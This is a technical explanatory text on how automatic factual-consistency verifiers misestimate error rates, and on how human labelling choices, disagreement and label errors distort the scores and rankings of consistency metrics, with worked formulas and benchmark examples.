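Many users run a verifier to find out how often a system makes unsupported claims. The share of claims it flags depends on both recalls:

f = e × Rᵢ + (1 − e) × (1 − R꜀)

Here f is the share of claims flagged, e is the true share of inconsistent claims, and Rᵢ and R꜀ are the recalls on inconsistent and consistent texts. The first term covers the errors the verifier catches, and the second covers its false alarms. For a system with a true error rate of 10%, metric A from the first example would flag 35% of the texts and metric B 14%. B's estimate is closer to the true rate, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

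The estimated error rate is correct only when the number of false alarms equals the number of missed errors. This happens at a true error rate of 60% for A and 17% for B. Each verifier overestimates the error rate when the true rate is below that point and underestimates it when the true rate is above.

On the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have similar balanced accuracies (68.5% and 68.8%), but GPT-4 Turbo underestimates the share of unsupported sentences and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates it. People labelled 19% to 20% of each summarisation system's sentences as unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6% to 13% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 30% to 36%. GPT-4 Turbo rejects few supported sentences and misses many unsupported ones, so its mistakes would cancel out if about 6% of sentences were unsupported. For MiniCheck-RoBERTa, that rate is about 40%.

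The difference grows for whole summaries. People labelled 49.0% of one system's summaries inconsistent, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19.2% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 78.8%. Although the two verifiers have practically the same score, someone deciding whether the task still needs work would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

One verifier can also err in different directions on different datasets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B slightly underestimated the error rate of every system on TofuEval-MediaSum, underestimated it by 9 to 11 points on REVEAL, and overestimated it by 4 to 23 points on RAGTruth-MARCO.

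### Comparing two systems

An estimate that is wrong by the same amount for every system would still rank the systems correctly. Rearranging the formula shows when this works:

f = (1 − R꜀) + J × e, where J = R꜀ + Rᵢ − 1

Youden's J is the sum of a metric's recalls on consistent and inconsistent outputs, minus 1, and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2. If a metric has the same two recalls on two systems' outputs, the difference between the shares it flags as inconsistent is J times the difference between the true shares. A true difference of 10 points becomes 5 points under metric A, whose J is 0.5, and 4 under metric B, whose J is 0.4. A higher J makes the difference easier to detect, which supports Collot and colleagues' argument for using balanced accuracy to choose a verifier for comparing models.

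A verifier's recall often differs between the systems it checks. Two GPT-4-based systems in ExpertQA have similar labelled error rates, 22.1% and 20.3%, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 74.8% of the first system's claims and 18.7% of the second's. It also exaggerated a real difference on RAGTruth-MARCO, where it flagged 4% to 8% of the claims by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24% to 28% of those by four open models, although the open models' labelled error rates were only 4% to 8%.

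Godbole and Jia tested how often such problems affect comparisons. For each pair of systems, they ran a significance test on the labelled error rates and repeated it on the verifier's flags. They counted a pair as misordered if the two results differed. GPT-4 Turbo misordered an average of 26% of pairs over eight datasets. They report an average of 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, though their results for the individual datasets average about 23%.

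Most of these mistakes concern whether a difference is significant, and very few concern which system is better. GPT-4 Turbo misordered 24 of 93 pairs. In 14 it found a significant difference that the labels didn't show, and in 10 it missed one that they did. Godbole and Jia write that no verifier reversed a significant difference, but their detailed results include one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth-MARCO.

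The misordering rate also depends on how different the systems are. On TofuEval-MediaSum, none of the 15 pairs of systems differed significantly according to the labels. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found no differences either, so it made no mistakes, but a verifier that accepted everything would also have made none. On LFQA, where error rates ranged from 7% to 79% and 14 of the 15 pairs differed, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified every pair correctly. Verifiers are therefore fairly reliable for finding large differences between systems but unreliable for close comparisons, which are common when developers test small improvements.

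### Correcting the estimates

Godbole and Jia tried to correct the estimated error rates using a small set of human labels. One method calibrates the threshold so that, on the labelled claims, the verifier flags the same share as people did. This requires a verifier that outputs a score. The other keeps the verdicts and solves the formula above for the true error rate:

e = (f − (1 − R꜀))/(R꜀ + Rᵢ − 1)

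Estimates outside the range 0 to 1 are set to the nearer limit. If metric A flags 35% of a system's texts, the estimate is (0.35 − 0.30)/0.50, or 10%, which is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, estimating the recalls from human-labelled examples and reporting a confidence interval.

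Godbole and Jia tested both methods with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth. They calibrated on one system's labelled claims, estimated the error rates of the other five, and repeated this for each of the six systems. They also tried the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. The table shows the estimates' average error in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Threshold matched to labels | Threshold with best balanced accuracy |
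|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO answers | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the threshold to the labels improved the estimates in all four parts, but choosing it for balanced accuracy made them all worse. Unsupported claims are rare in most of RAGTruth, and balanced accuracy favours a threshold that catches them even if it also produces many false alarms, as with metric A at an error rate of 10%.

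A matched threshold estimates error rates accurately only for systems whose true error rate is close to the calibration system's. With a J of 0.5 and a threshold matched at 10%, a system with a true error rate of 30% would appear to have a rate of 20%. The method may therefore do worse when systems' error rates differ more than those in RAGTruth.

The formula helped only on the MARCO answers. Much of the damage came from calibrating on systems that rarely made errors. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error rate of 0.8%, which left few examples for estimating the recall on inconsistent texts. Calibrating on it produced an average error of 65.6 points, compared with 4.5 without correction. Calibrating on any of the four open models, whose error rates were 5% to 14%, reduced the average error to between 1.8 and 2.4 points. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the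 system with the lowest error rate. On the recent news summaries, however, the formula made the estimates worse whichever system they used.

The formula also divides by J, which magnifies any mistake in the recalls when the verifier is weak. A balanced accuracy of 60%, as on ExpertQA, means a J of 0.2, so a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about four or five points when errors are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can bias comparisons when several models share one calibration. Suppose metric A's recall on consistent texts is 70% for the calibration system but 65% for a new system with a true error rate of 10%. A would flag 39.5% of the new system's texts, and the formula would put that system's error rate at 19%.

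## How the human labels are made and where they go wrong

All of these scores are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct. But annotators followed different instructions in each dataset, and researchers used different rules to convert their answers to yes or no. Some labels are wrong, and others are for texts that careful readers can interpret differently.

### Annotators and their instructions

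The table shows where the labels in five of the datasets in *TRUE* came from.

| Dataset | Annotators | Question | Counts as consistent in TRUE if |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Three crowd workers per sentence | Is this sentence consistent with the article? | A majority accepts every sentence |
| SummEval | Three experts and five crowd workers per summary | How consistent is the summary, from 1 to 5? | All three experts give it 5 |
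| FRANK | Three annotators per sentence | Which types of factual error does this sentence contain, if any? | A majority accepts every sentence |
| MNBM | Three annotators per summary | Does the summary contain hallucinations? | A majority finds none |
| Q² | One of the paper's authors per reply | Is the reply consistent with the passage? | That author says yes |

For QAGS, Wang and colleagues paid workers 15 cents per summary and another 85 cents for passing three checks. To pass, workers had to spend at least 30 seconds on the task, explain each decision and judge two test sentences correctly. One test sentence was copied exactly from the article, and the other was a garbled mixture of two article sentences.

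The QAGS instructions also told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent. SummEval rates fluency separately, so the same text can get a different label there. One of its summaries describes a Buckingham Palace guard's fall as "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave this summary an average of 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, which makes it consistent in *TRUE*. A QAGS worker following the instructions would have marked the sentence inconsistent.

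In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the crowd workers did not separate the two qualities as well as the experts did. They gave the "camera camera camera" summary 3.2 for consistency and gave 3.4 to another summary of the same article, which said the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave the second summary 2.0. *TRUE* uses only the experts' ratings.

For XSum, Wang and colleagues also put the original introduction back at the top of each article. Workers had struggled to find errors because the summaries often contained facts, such as first names, that were missing from the article. A metric given only the rest of the article could correctly mark a name as unsupported and still disagree with the label.

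### How well annotators agree

The usual measures of agreement are Cohen's κ, for two annotators, and Krippendorff's α, for any number of them, as *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) explains. Both correct for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For κ the formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement has a large effect when one label is rare. If two annotators each call half of the texts consistent and agree on 86% of them, κ is 0.72. If each calls 90% consistent, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 86% gives a κ of only 0.22. For one task with very unbalanced labels, *UniSumEval* (2024) therefore uses Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to the imbalance.

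In QAGS, α was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum. Class imbalance doesn't explain the low figure for XSum, because almost half of those summaries were labelled consistent. For SummEval, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives an α of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. A second, corrective round raised the experts' agreement to 0.71.

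The crowd workers agreed with each other more than the experts initially did, even though their ratings were worse at distinguishing false summaries from clumsily written ones. Their scores on the four qualities were also highly correlated, which suggests that they were rating overall quality, so high agreement does not show that raters answered the question on the form.

The Q² replies have only one label each, so the labels can't show where a second reader would have disagreed.

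### Ratings, rankings and crowd workers

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (not the MiniCheck team) tested whether the form of the question affects the reliability of human labels. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), crowd workers judged four systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 100 XSum articles. Some rated each summary from 1 to 5. Others used *best-worst scaling*, choosing the most and least consistent of the four summaries of an article. The team then tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers also rated how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

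The table gives α for individual summaries and split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the systems' scores when the annotations are divided into two groups.

| Method | α, CNN/DailyMail | α, XSum | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
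| Best-worst scaling with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, workers' agreement on five-point ratings was barely above chance. Most summaries had few errors and got a 4 or 5, so workers had little basis for telling them apart. To rank the summaries, workers had to look for differences. On XSum, where the systems differed more, ratings did about as well as rankings.

Individual workers were also inconsistent. When 43 of them repeated 860 ratings a week later, without advance notice, their scores on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points.

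Split-half reliability is much higher than α because averaging over many summaries cancels out individual mistakes, though the correlations are rough with only four systems. Tang and colleagues consider the system ranking more important, since the usual aim is to find the best summariser. *TRUE* and LLM-AggreFact test metrics on individual texts, where the labels are least reliable. Best-worst scaling can't simply replace these benchmarks' labels, because the best of four summaries may still contain an error.

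### Turning answers into yes or no

Suppose three people read a three-sentence summary, and one of them thinks the second sentence overstates the source.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 consistent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence 2 consistent? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence 3 consistent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole summary, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | |

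The summary is consistent under the QAGS rule, because a majority of annotators accepts every sentence, but inconsistent under the SummEval rule, because one rating is below 5. A metric that classifies the summary as consistent would therefore be counted as right on QAGS and wrong on SummEval.

The SummEval rule, which requires all three experts to give a summary a 5, catches more errors than a majority vote but also rejects more consistent summaries. If each expert had an independent 10% chance of scoring a consistent summary below 5, the SummEval rule would mislabel 27% of such summaries, and a majority vote about 3%. If each expert had an independent 30% chance of missing a real error, the SummEval rule would label 3% of inconsistent summaries as consistent, and a majority vote 22%.

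Benchmarks can convert the same annotations into different labels. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists the rules behind several collections. In *TRUE*, a FRANK summary is consistent if a majority of annotators accepts each sentence. In the SummaC benchmark, a majority must find no error anywhere in the summary. If each of three annotators objects to a different sentence, every sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary is consistent under *TRUE* but inconsistent under SummaC, because all three annotators found an error.

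Wang and colleagues averaged the majority votes over sentences instead of giving each summary a yes-or-no label, so a three-sentence summary with one rejected sentence scored 0.67. That suits a metric like QAGS, which also averages. *TRUE* labels the same summary inconsistent.

### Averaging bias

SummEval's conversion assumes that an expert who finds one false sentence won't give the summary a 5. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether people apply this strict rule or accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call *averaging bias*.

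Their four benchmarks mostly lack labels for single sentences, so the team had five open language models score each sentence as faithful (1) or not (0). For each summary, they took the minimum of these scores, which follows the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit. They then correlated both with the benchmark's label.

With perfect judges and strict annotators, the minimum would have a correlation of 1. The correlation ρ for the mean would be lower:

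ρ² = M × p^(M−1)/(1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

M is the number of sentences, and p is the probability that a sentence is faithful. The formula assumes that p is the same for every sentence and that each sentence's faithfulness is independent of the others'. For three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is 0.95. If the judges are accurate enough and the mean does at least as well as the minimum in practice, the annotators probably weren't applying the strict rule.

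Each cell gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.18 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.26, 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.39, 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.40 |
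| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with perfect judges, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging, so a small gap doesn't prove that annotators were strict.

Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence.

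| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One SummEval summary said that Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said their manager was six games from the title. Other confirmed cases are more debatable, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which is stray text from a government report and makes no claim about the report's subject.

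### How strong the evidence is

The two benchmarks with uniform results are weak evidence about annotators. Nobody labelled the HaluEval summaries. The benchmark counts every CNN/DailyMail reference summary as faithful and every deliberately wrong summary written by ChatGPT as unfaithful. Some reference summaries may well contain errors, which would make their labels wrong, but these label errors can't come from annotators averaging.

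AggreFact-Other consists of claims from LLM-AggreFact that a program had split into two or more sentences. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues checked, 54% of the resulting pieces were fragments or otherwise unclear. A judge that rejects a fragment lowers the minimum to 0, even if the claim is correct. For two of the five judges, the maximum, which needs only one faithful sentence, correlated better than the mean. The maximum would be a poor rule for consistency, so false alarms probably explain part of the result.

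In AggreFact-CNN, only the 399 SummEval summaries had a single overall consistency rating. The labels for the other 618 come from annotators who marked specific errors, so these labels depend less on a general impression.

The judges' mistakes are a further problem because they affect the minimum more than the mean. The judges were fairly small models prompted to reject a sentence when in doubt. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their test works on AggreFact-CNN if a judge misjudges fewer than 17.5% of sentences. The measured error rates were 12% to 16%, but they came from only 82 sentences, and all five confidence intervals extend above 17.5%.

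The choice of score also matters. When the team computed ROC AUC from the judges' probabilities, the minimum beat the mean for four of the five judges on AggreFact-Other. HaluEval was the only dataset where the mean still beat the minimum for every judge.

A follow-up test used sentences from the TofuEval and MSumBench datasets that people had labelled individually. A language model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the mean claim score again beat the minimum for every judge. One sentence labelled faithful cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But the researchers confirmed an error in only 9 of the 20 flagged sentences they checked.

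The manual checks show that annotators accept some texts with clear local errors. It is still unknown how often they do so because they average their judgement over the whole text rather than because they miss the error.

### Why a lenient metric can win

If annotators average over the sentences in a summary, metrics that do the same will tend to score better against their labels. Suppose 100 three-sentence summaries include 60 with no errors, 25 with one false sentence and 15 with two or three. A strict metric rejects all 40 summaries that contain an error, while a lenient one rejects only the 15 that are mostly false.

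| Labels | Strict metric, balanced accuracy | Lenient metric, balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annotators reject any error | 100% | 69% |
| Annotators accept mostly correct summaries | 85% | 100% |

Under the second set of labels, the strict metric loses points for 25 errors that it correctly found. Even so, the lenient metric moves ahead in this example only if annotators accept more than 80% of the summaries with one false sentence. Real metrics usually have much closer scores, so a weaker bias could reverse their order.

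### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

A label is wrong if it breaks the benchmark's own definition, as with the Barcelona summary, while an item is ambiguous if careful readers can defend either label. Seo and colleagues separated the two by having pairs of annotators review cases where a language-model verifier disagreed with the original label. Each annotator judged whether the verifier's reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable.

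When both annotators found nothing debatable, the original label was counted as wrong if they both judged the reasoning correct, and the verifier was counted as wrong if they both judged it incorrect. After a second review to remove annotators' mistakes, all other cases were treated as ambiguous. The pairs agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round, although all the annotators had co-written the paper.

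Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by the main cause:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source discusses a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim says it apologised. |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The source lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants, and the claim says the language has the Spanish ñ. |
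| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198". |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these groups. Many of the disputes are about how much a reader may infer. Few people would object to "around 198", but a verifier told to accept only what the source states might. A clearer guideline could settle such cases, but a rule about rounding or outside knowledge would not settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology.

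Similar claims can also have opposite labels in different datasets, so a verifier that treats them alike will get one of them wrong. In MSumBench, annotators accepted a claim that a resolution had unanimous support, although the source said only that "the ayes have it". In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the source said that a council motion "carries", and the claim that the vote was unanimous was originally labelled unsupported.

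### Keeping the disagreement

Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous items from their main test set, but Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, argue for keeping them, along with every annotator's answer. Their dataset pairs Wikipedia passages with about 10,700 claims based on questions people had typed into a search engine. A passage got five or more labels if either of the first two annotators thought it supported or refuted the claim.

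Annotators compared the claim that it is illegal to record a conversation in Illinois with a passage in which this applies to secret recordings. Some thought the passage refuted the claim, while others thought it neither supported nor refuted it, because the claim doesn't specify whether the recording is secret. Glockner and colleagues keep both answers by using *soft labels*, which give the share of annotators who chose each one. If two of five chose "refuted" and three chose "neutral", a model should predict 40% for "refuted" and 60% for "neutral".

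Several of their results suggest that carelessness alone does not explain such disagreement. When the researchers reviewed annotators' work, they found mistakes under the guidelines in only 3.2% of tasks. Annotators could also mark a passage as uncertain. Among passages with at least five labels, α was 0.21 where someone had marked uncertainty and 0.55 elsewhere, so people often knew that another reading was possible. Annotators who reached different verdicts on a passage also tended to rely on different sentences. Agreement about which sentences were evidence was 0.26 overall, but 0.57 among those who gave the same verdict.

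Soft labels would change how researchers test consistency metrics. If three of five annotators call a summary consistent, its soft label is 0.6, and a metric that scores it 0.6 is closer to the label than one that scores it 1.0. With a yes-or-no label, all that matters is whether the score falls above or below the threshold. But ROC AUC and balanced accuracy both need yes-or-no labels, and soft labels also preserve any careless answers.

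Converting the labels to yes or no removes some disagreements by itself. In the Illinois case, "refuted" and "neutral" both count as inconsistent under the rules in *TRUE*, so the annotators would agree completely. Disputes between "supported" and "neutral" remain. The existing data give little indication of how common they are, because three votes can only be unanimous or split two to one, and the Q² dataset has just one vote per reply.

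## What wrong labels do to a score and to a ranking

Wrong labels usually lower a good metric's score, but they don't always change which metric ranks first. The effect on the ranking depends on whether the errors fall at random, mostly in one class, or on the same texts that the metrics get wrong. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

### Random errors

Suppose annotators mislabel 10 of 100 texts at random, and a metric judges 85% of texts correctly. It agrees with the label on 85% of the 90 correctly labelled texts, or 76.5. On the ten mislabelled texts it agrees with the label only when it is wrong itself, which adds 1.5. Its measured accuracy is 78%. For any error rate e:

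measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy) = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

A perfect metric would score 1 − e, here 90%. A metric with a true accuracy of 80% would score 74%, so the five-point gap between it and the 85% metric shrinks to four points. The expected order stays the same if fewer than half the labels are wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) derives a version of this formula for any number of classes and tests it on images of handwritten digits with 36% of the labels changed at random. A neural network's measured accuracy followed the predicted line almost exactly.

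### Errors in one direction

Annotators may miss errors in inconsistent texts more often than they imagine errors in consistent ones. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are inconsistent, and annotators label 20% of those "consistent" but make no other mistakes.

| | Strict metric | Lenient metric |
|---|---:|---:|
| True recall on consistent texts | 80% | 92% |
| True recall on inconsistent texts | 92% | 78% |
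| True accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 77.6% | 79.4% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 79.2% |

The strict metric again loses points for errors it correctly found, so its measured accuracy is lower even though it is the better metric. Toner and Storkey proved that the best model is guaranteed to rank first, for every possible set of models and data, if and only if label errors are equally likely for every text and every class.

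The ranking can still hold without that guarantee. Toner and Storkey used wrongly labelled images to decide when to stop training a neural network. In 93% of their settings, the result was about as good as with clean labels, even though many settings had uneven errors. But when they chose between decision trees of different depths with 42% of the labels wrong, they picked a tree with an accuracy 18% below the best. The neural networks were successive versions of one model, so they were more alike than an entailment metric and a question-answering metric are.

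### Balanced accuracy and rare classes

Balanced accuracy kept the strict metric ahead in the example above, and this follows from a general rule. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that for both balanced accuracy and ROC AUC:

measured score − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true score − 0.5)

Here, a is the share of texts labelled consistent that are really inconsistent, and b is the share of texts labelled inconsistent that are really consistent. The rule assumes that the mislabelled texts are a random sample of their true class.

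For ROC AUC, the rule follows from comparing one text labelled consistent with one labelled inconsistent. If both labels are right, the probability that the metric scores the first text higher is its true AUC. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 − AUC. If only one is wrong, both texts are truly in the same class, so the probability is one half. Weighting these probabilities by how often each case occurs gives the formula.

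a and b are the same for every metric tested on the dataset, so all the scores move towards 0.5 by the same factor and their expected order doesn't change. Menon and colleagues showed that no other weighting of the two classes' error rates has this property for all kinds of class-dependent error.

The factor can be small even when few labels are wrong, because a and b are the shares of wrong labels within each labelled class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are consistent and annotators mislabel 5% of each class.

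| | Truly consistent | Truly inconsistent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled consistent | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Labelled inconsistent | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Almost a third of the texts labelled consistent are mislabelled. A perfect metric accepts only 95 of those 140 texts (67.9%) and rejects 855 of the other 860 (99.4%), so its balanced accuracy is 83.6%. With 500 texts in each class and the same error rate, its balanced accuracy would be 95%. The next table shows a perfect metric's balanced accuracy for other class shares.

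| True share of the rarer class | 5% of each class mislabelled | 10% of each class mislabelled |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 65.8% |

Real annotators don't mislabel both classes at the same rate. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had experts recheck labels that language models disputed in samples from four datasets in *TRUE*. They found error rates from 6.2% in PAWS to 21.2% in BEGIN. In MNBM, 16.9% of the labels were wrong, and the original annotators had called only 10.6% of the summaries consistent. If they had mislabelled 16.9% of each class, they would have called at least 16.9% of the summaries consistent, even if none were, so they must have mislabelled consistent summaries at a higher rate than inconsistent ones.

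How much these errors lower a score depends on which summaries are mislabelled. If the 16.9% of MNBM labels that are wrong were all consistent summaries labelled inconsistent, a perfect metric would have a balanced accuracy of about 90%. If 4 of those 16.9 percentage points were instead inconsistent summaries labelled consistent, its balanced accuracy would be about 74%. The overall error rate is therefore not enough to correct a score.

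### Averages over several datasets

Random label errors can change how metrics rank on their average across datasets, even when they don't change the ranking on any single dataset. Suppose metric A has a true ROC AUC of 0.90 on dataset 1 and 0.80 on dataset 2, while metric B has 0.82 and 0.87. The labels in dataset 1 contain the errors from the 1,000-text example, and those in dataset 2 are correct.

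| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dataset 1, true | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| Dataset 1, measured | 0.769 | 0.715 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.800 | 0.870 |
| True average | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Measured average | 0.785 | 0.793 |

Metric A still leads on dataset 1, but by 5.4 points instead of 8, which no longer offsets its seven-point deficit on dataset 2. An average over several datasets therefore gives less weight to differences measured with poor labels and favours metrics that do well where the labels are clean.

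The entailment metric ANLI leads Q² by 0.8 points on average in *TRUE*, although Q² leads by more than eight points on both DialFact and its own dataset. If 15% of the labels in each class of those two datasets were wrong at random, and the labels in the other datasets were all correct, Q²'s true leads on the two would be about 12 points and the two metrics would have the same average. The 15% error rate is hypothetical, but it is lower than the rate Nahum and colleagues found in BEGIN.

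### Small samples

These formulas describe what to expect over many texts, but QAGS-CNNDM has only 235. On a sample of that size, a metric with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/235), or 2.6 points, so its measured accuracy could be five points too high or too low. Wrong labels make close comparisons on a dataset this small even less certain.

Suppose two metrics with true accuracies of 85% and 80% give different verdicts on 20% of the texts, or 47 of the 235. The better metric should be right on about 29 of these and the weaker one on about 18. The standard error of the five-point gap is √((0.20 − 0.05²)/235), or 2.9 points, so the weaker metric would come out ahead in about 4% of such samples. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the expected gap falls to four points while the standard error stays at 2.9, and the weaker metric would come out ahead in about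 8% of samples. Bringing this back to 4% would take about 367 texts, which is (1/0.8)², or 1.56, times as many.

Only the 47 disputed texts affect the gap. On the other 188, both metrics give the same verdict, so a wrong label changes both scores equally. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for writing code, makes the same point about its own labels, roughly 16% of which are wrong. Treating the errors as separate for each model would overstate the random variation in the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. A 10% error rate therefore doesn't by itself make a five-point lead meaningless.

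The winner's score on a small dataset is also likely to be too high, because the metric that comes first is often one that the sample happened to favour. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 leaderboards for language models. Correcting for it lowered the top score by more than one point on seven of them, and on 12 of the 14 the data couldn't separate the leader from at least one other model.

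Researchers sometimes test a ranking by changing labels at random and scoring the models again. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, did this 1,000 times, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original, depending on the assumed error rate. Such a test can show that random errors are harmless, but *XL-SafetyBench* notes that it doesn't rule out systematic bias.

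### Shared mistakes

Annotators and metrics may get the same texts wrong, for example because a passage is hard to follow or because the metric was trained on labels from similar annotators. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and two metrics each have a true accuracy of 85%. The first, the independent metric, is equally likely to make a mistake on correctly labelled and mislabelled texts. The second, the overlapping metric, makes 15 mistakes per 100 texts, 6 of them on the 10 mislabelled texts.

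| Per 100 texts | Independent metric | Overlapping metric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metric and label both right | 76.5 | 81 |
| Metric and label both wrong | 1.5 | 6 |
| Measured accuracy | 78% | 87% |

The two metrics are equally accurate, but their scores differ by nine points. In general:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − e + 2s

where s is the share of all texts that both the annotators and the metric get wrong. Each additional point of shared mistakes raises the score by two points. An overlapping metric with a true accuracy of only 80% would still score 82% if it had the same six points of shared mistakes, four points more than the independent metric.

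A metric can even score higher than a perfect one. If all ten mislabelled texts were among the overlapping metric's 15 mistakes, it would score 95% and a perfect metric would score 90%. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020, not the TRIVIA+ team) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no metric has a higher expected score than a perfect one if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the text's true class and the correct label is the most common one in each class. The first condition fails when wrong labels are concentrated on the texts the metric gets wrong.

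*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example from image classification. One classifier scored 46.5% on noisy labels and 65.8% on clean labels. Another scored 45.9% and 69.9%, so it ranked slightly lower on the noisy labels but about four points higher on the clean ones.

Two datasets can also agree on a wrong ranking because they share labelling errors. *SALUS* (2026) estimated that 37% of the labels are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Systems with nearly equal scores on that set usually ranked in the same order on the hidden test set, more often than chance would explain. *SALUS* points out that the two sets may contain the same kinds of labelling error. Agreement between two datasets labelled in the same way is therefore weak evidence that their ranking is right.

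It is hard to tell from a metric's apparent mistakes whether it shares the annotators' errors. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 texts that all three of the best metrics in *TRUE* had apparently misjudged, and found that 35 were mislabelled, compared with ten of 100 randomly chosen texts. They concluded that wrong labels are typical of hard examples. However, random label errors would produce a similar pattern. A metric's apparent mistakes include every mislabelled text that it judged correctly, so they will always contain a high share of label errors if the metric is good. For example, the independent metric above disagrees with the label on 22 of every 100 texts, and the label is wrong on 8.5 of those, or 39%.

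### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or each example in a sample for the largest datasets. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10.1% for the drawings in QuickDraw.

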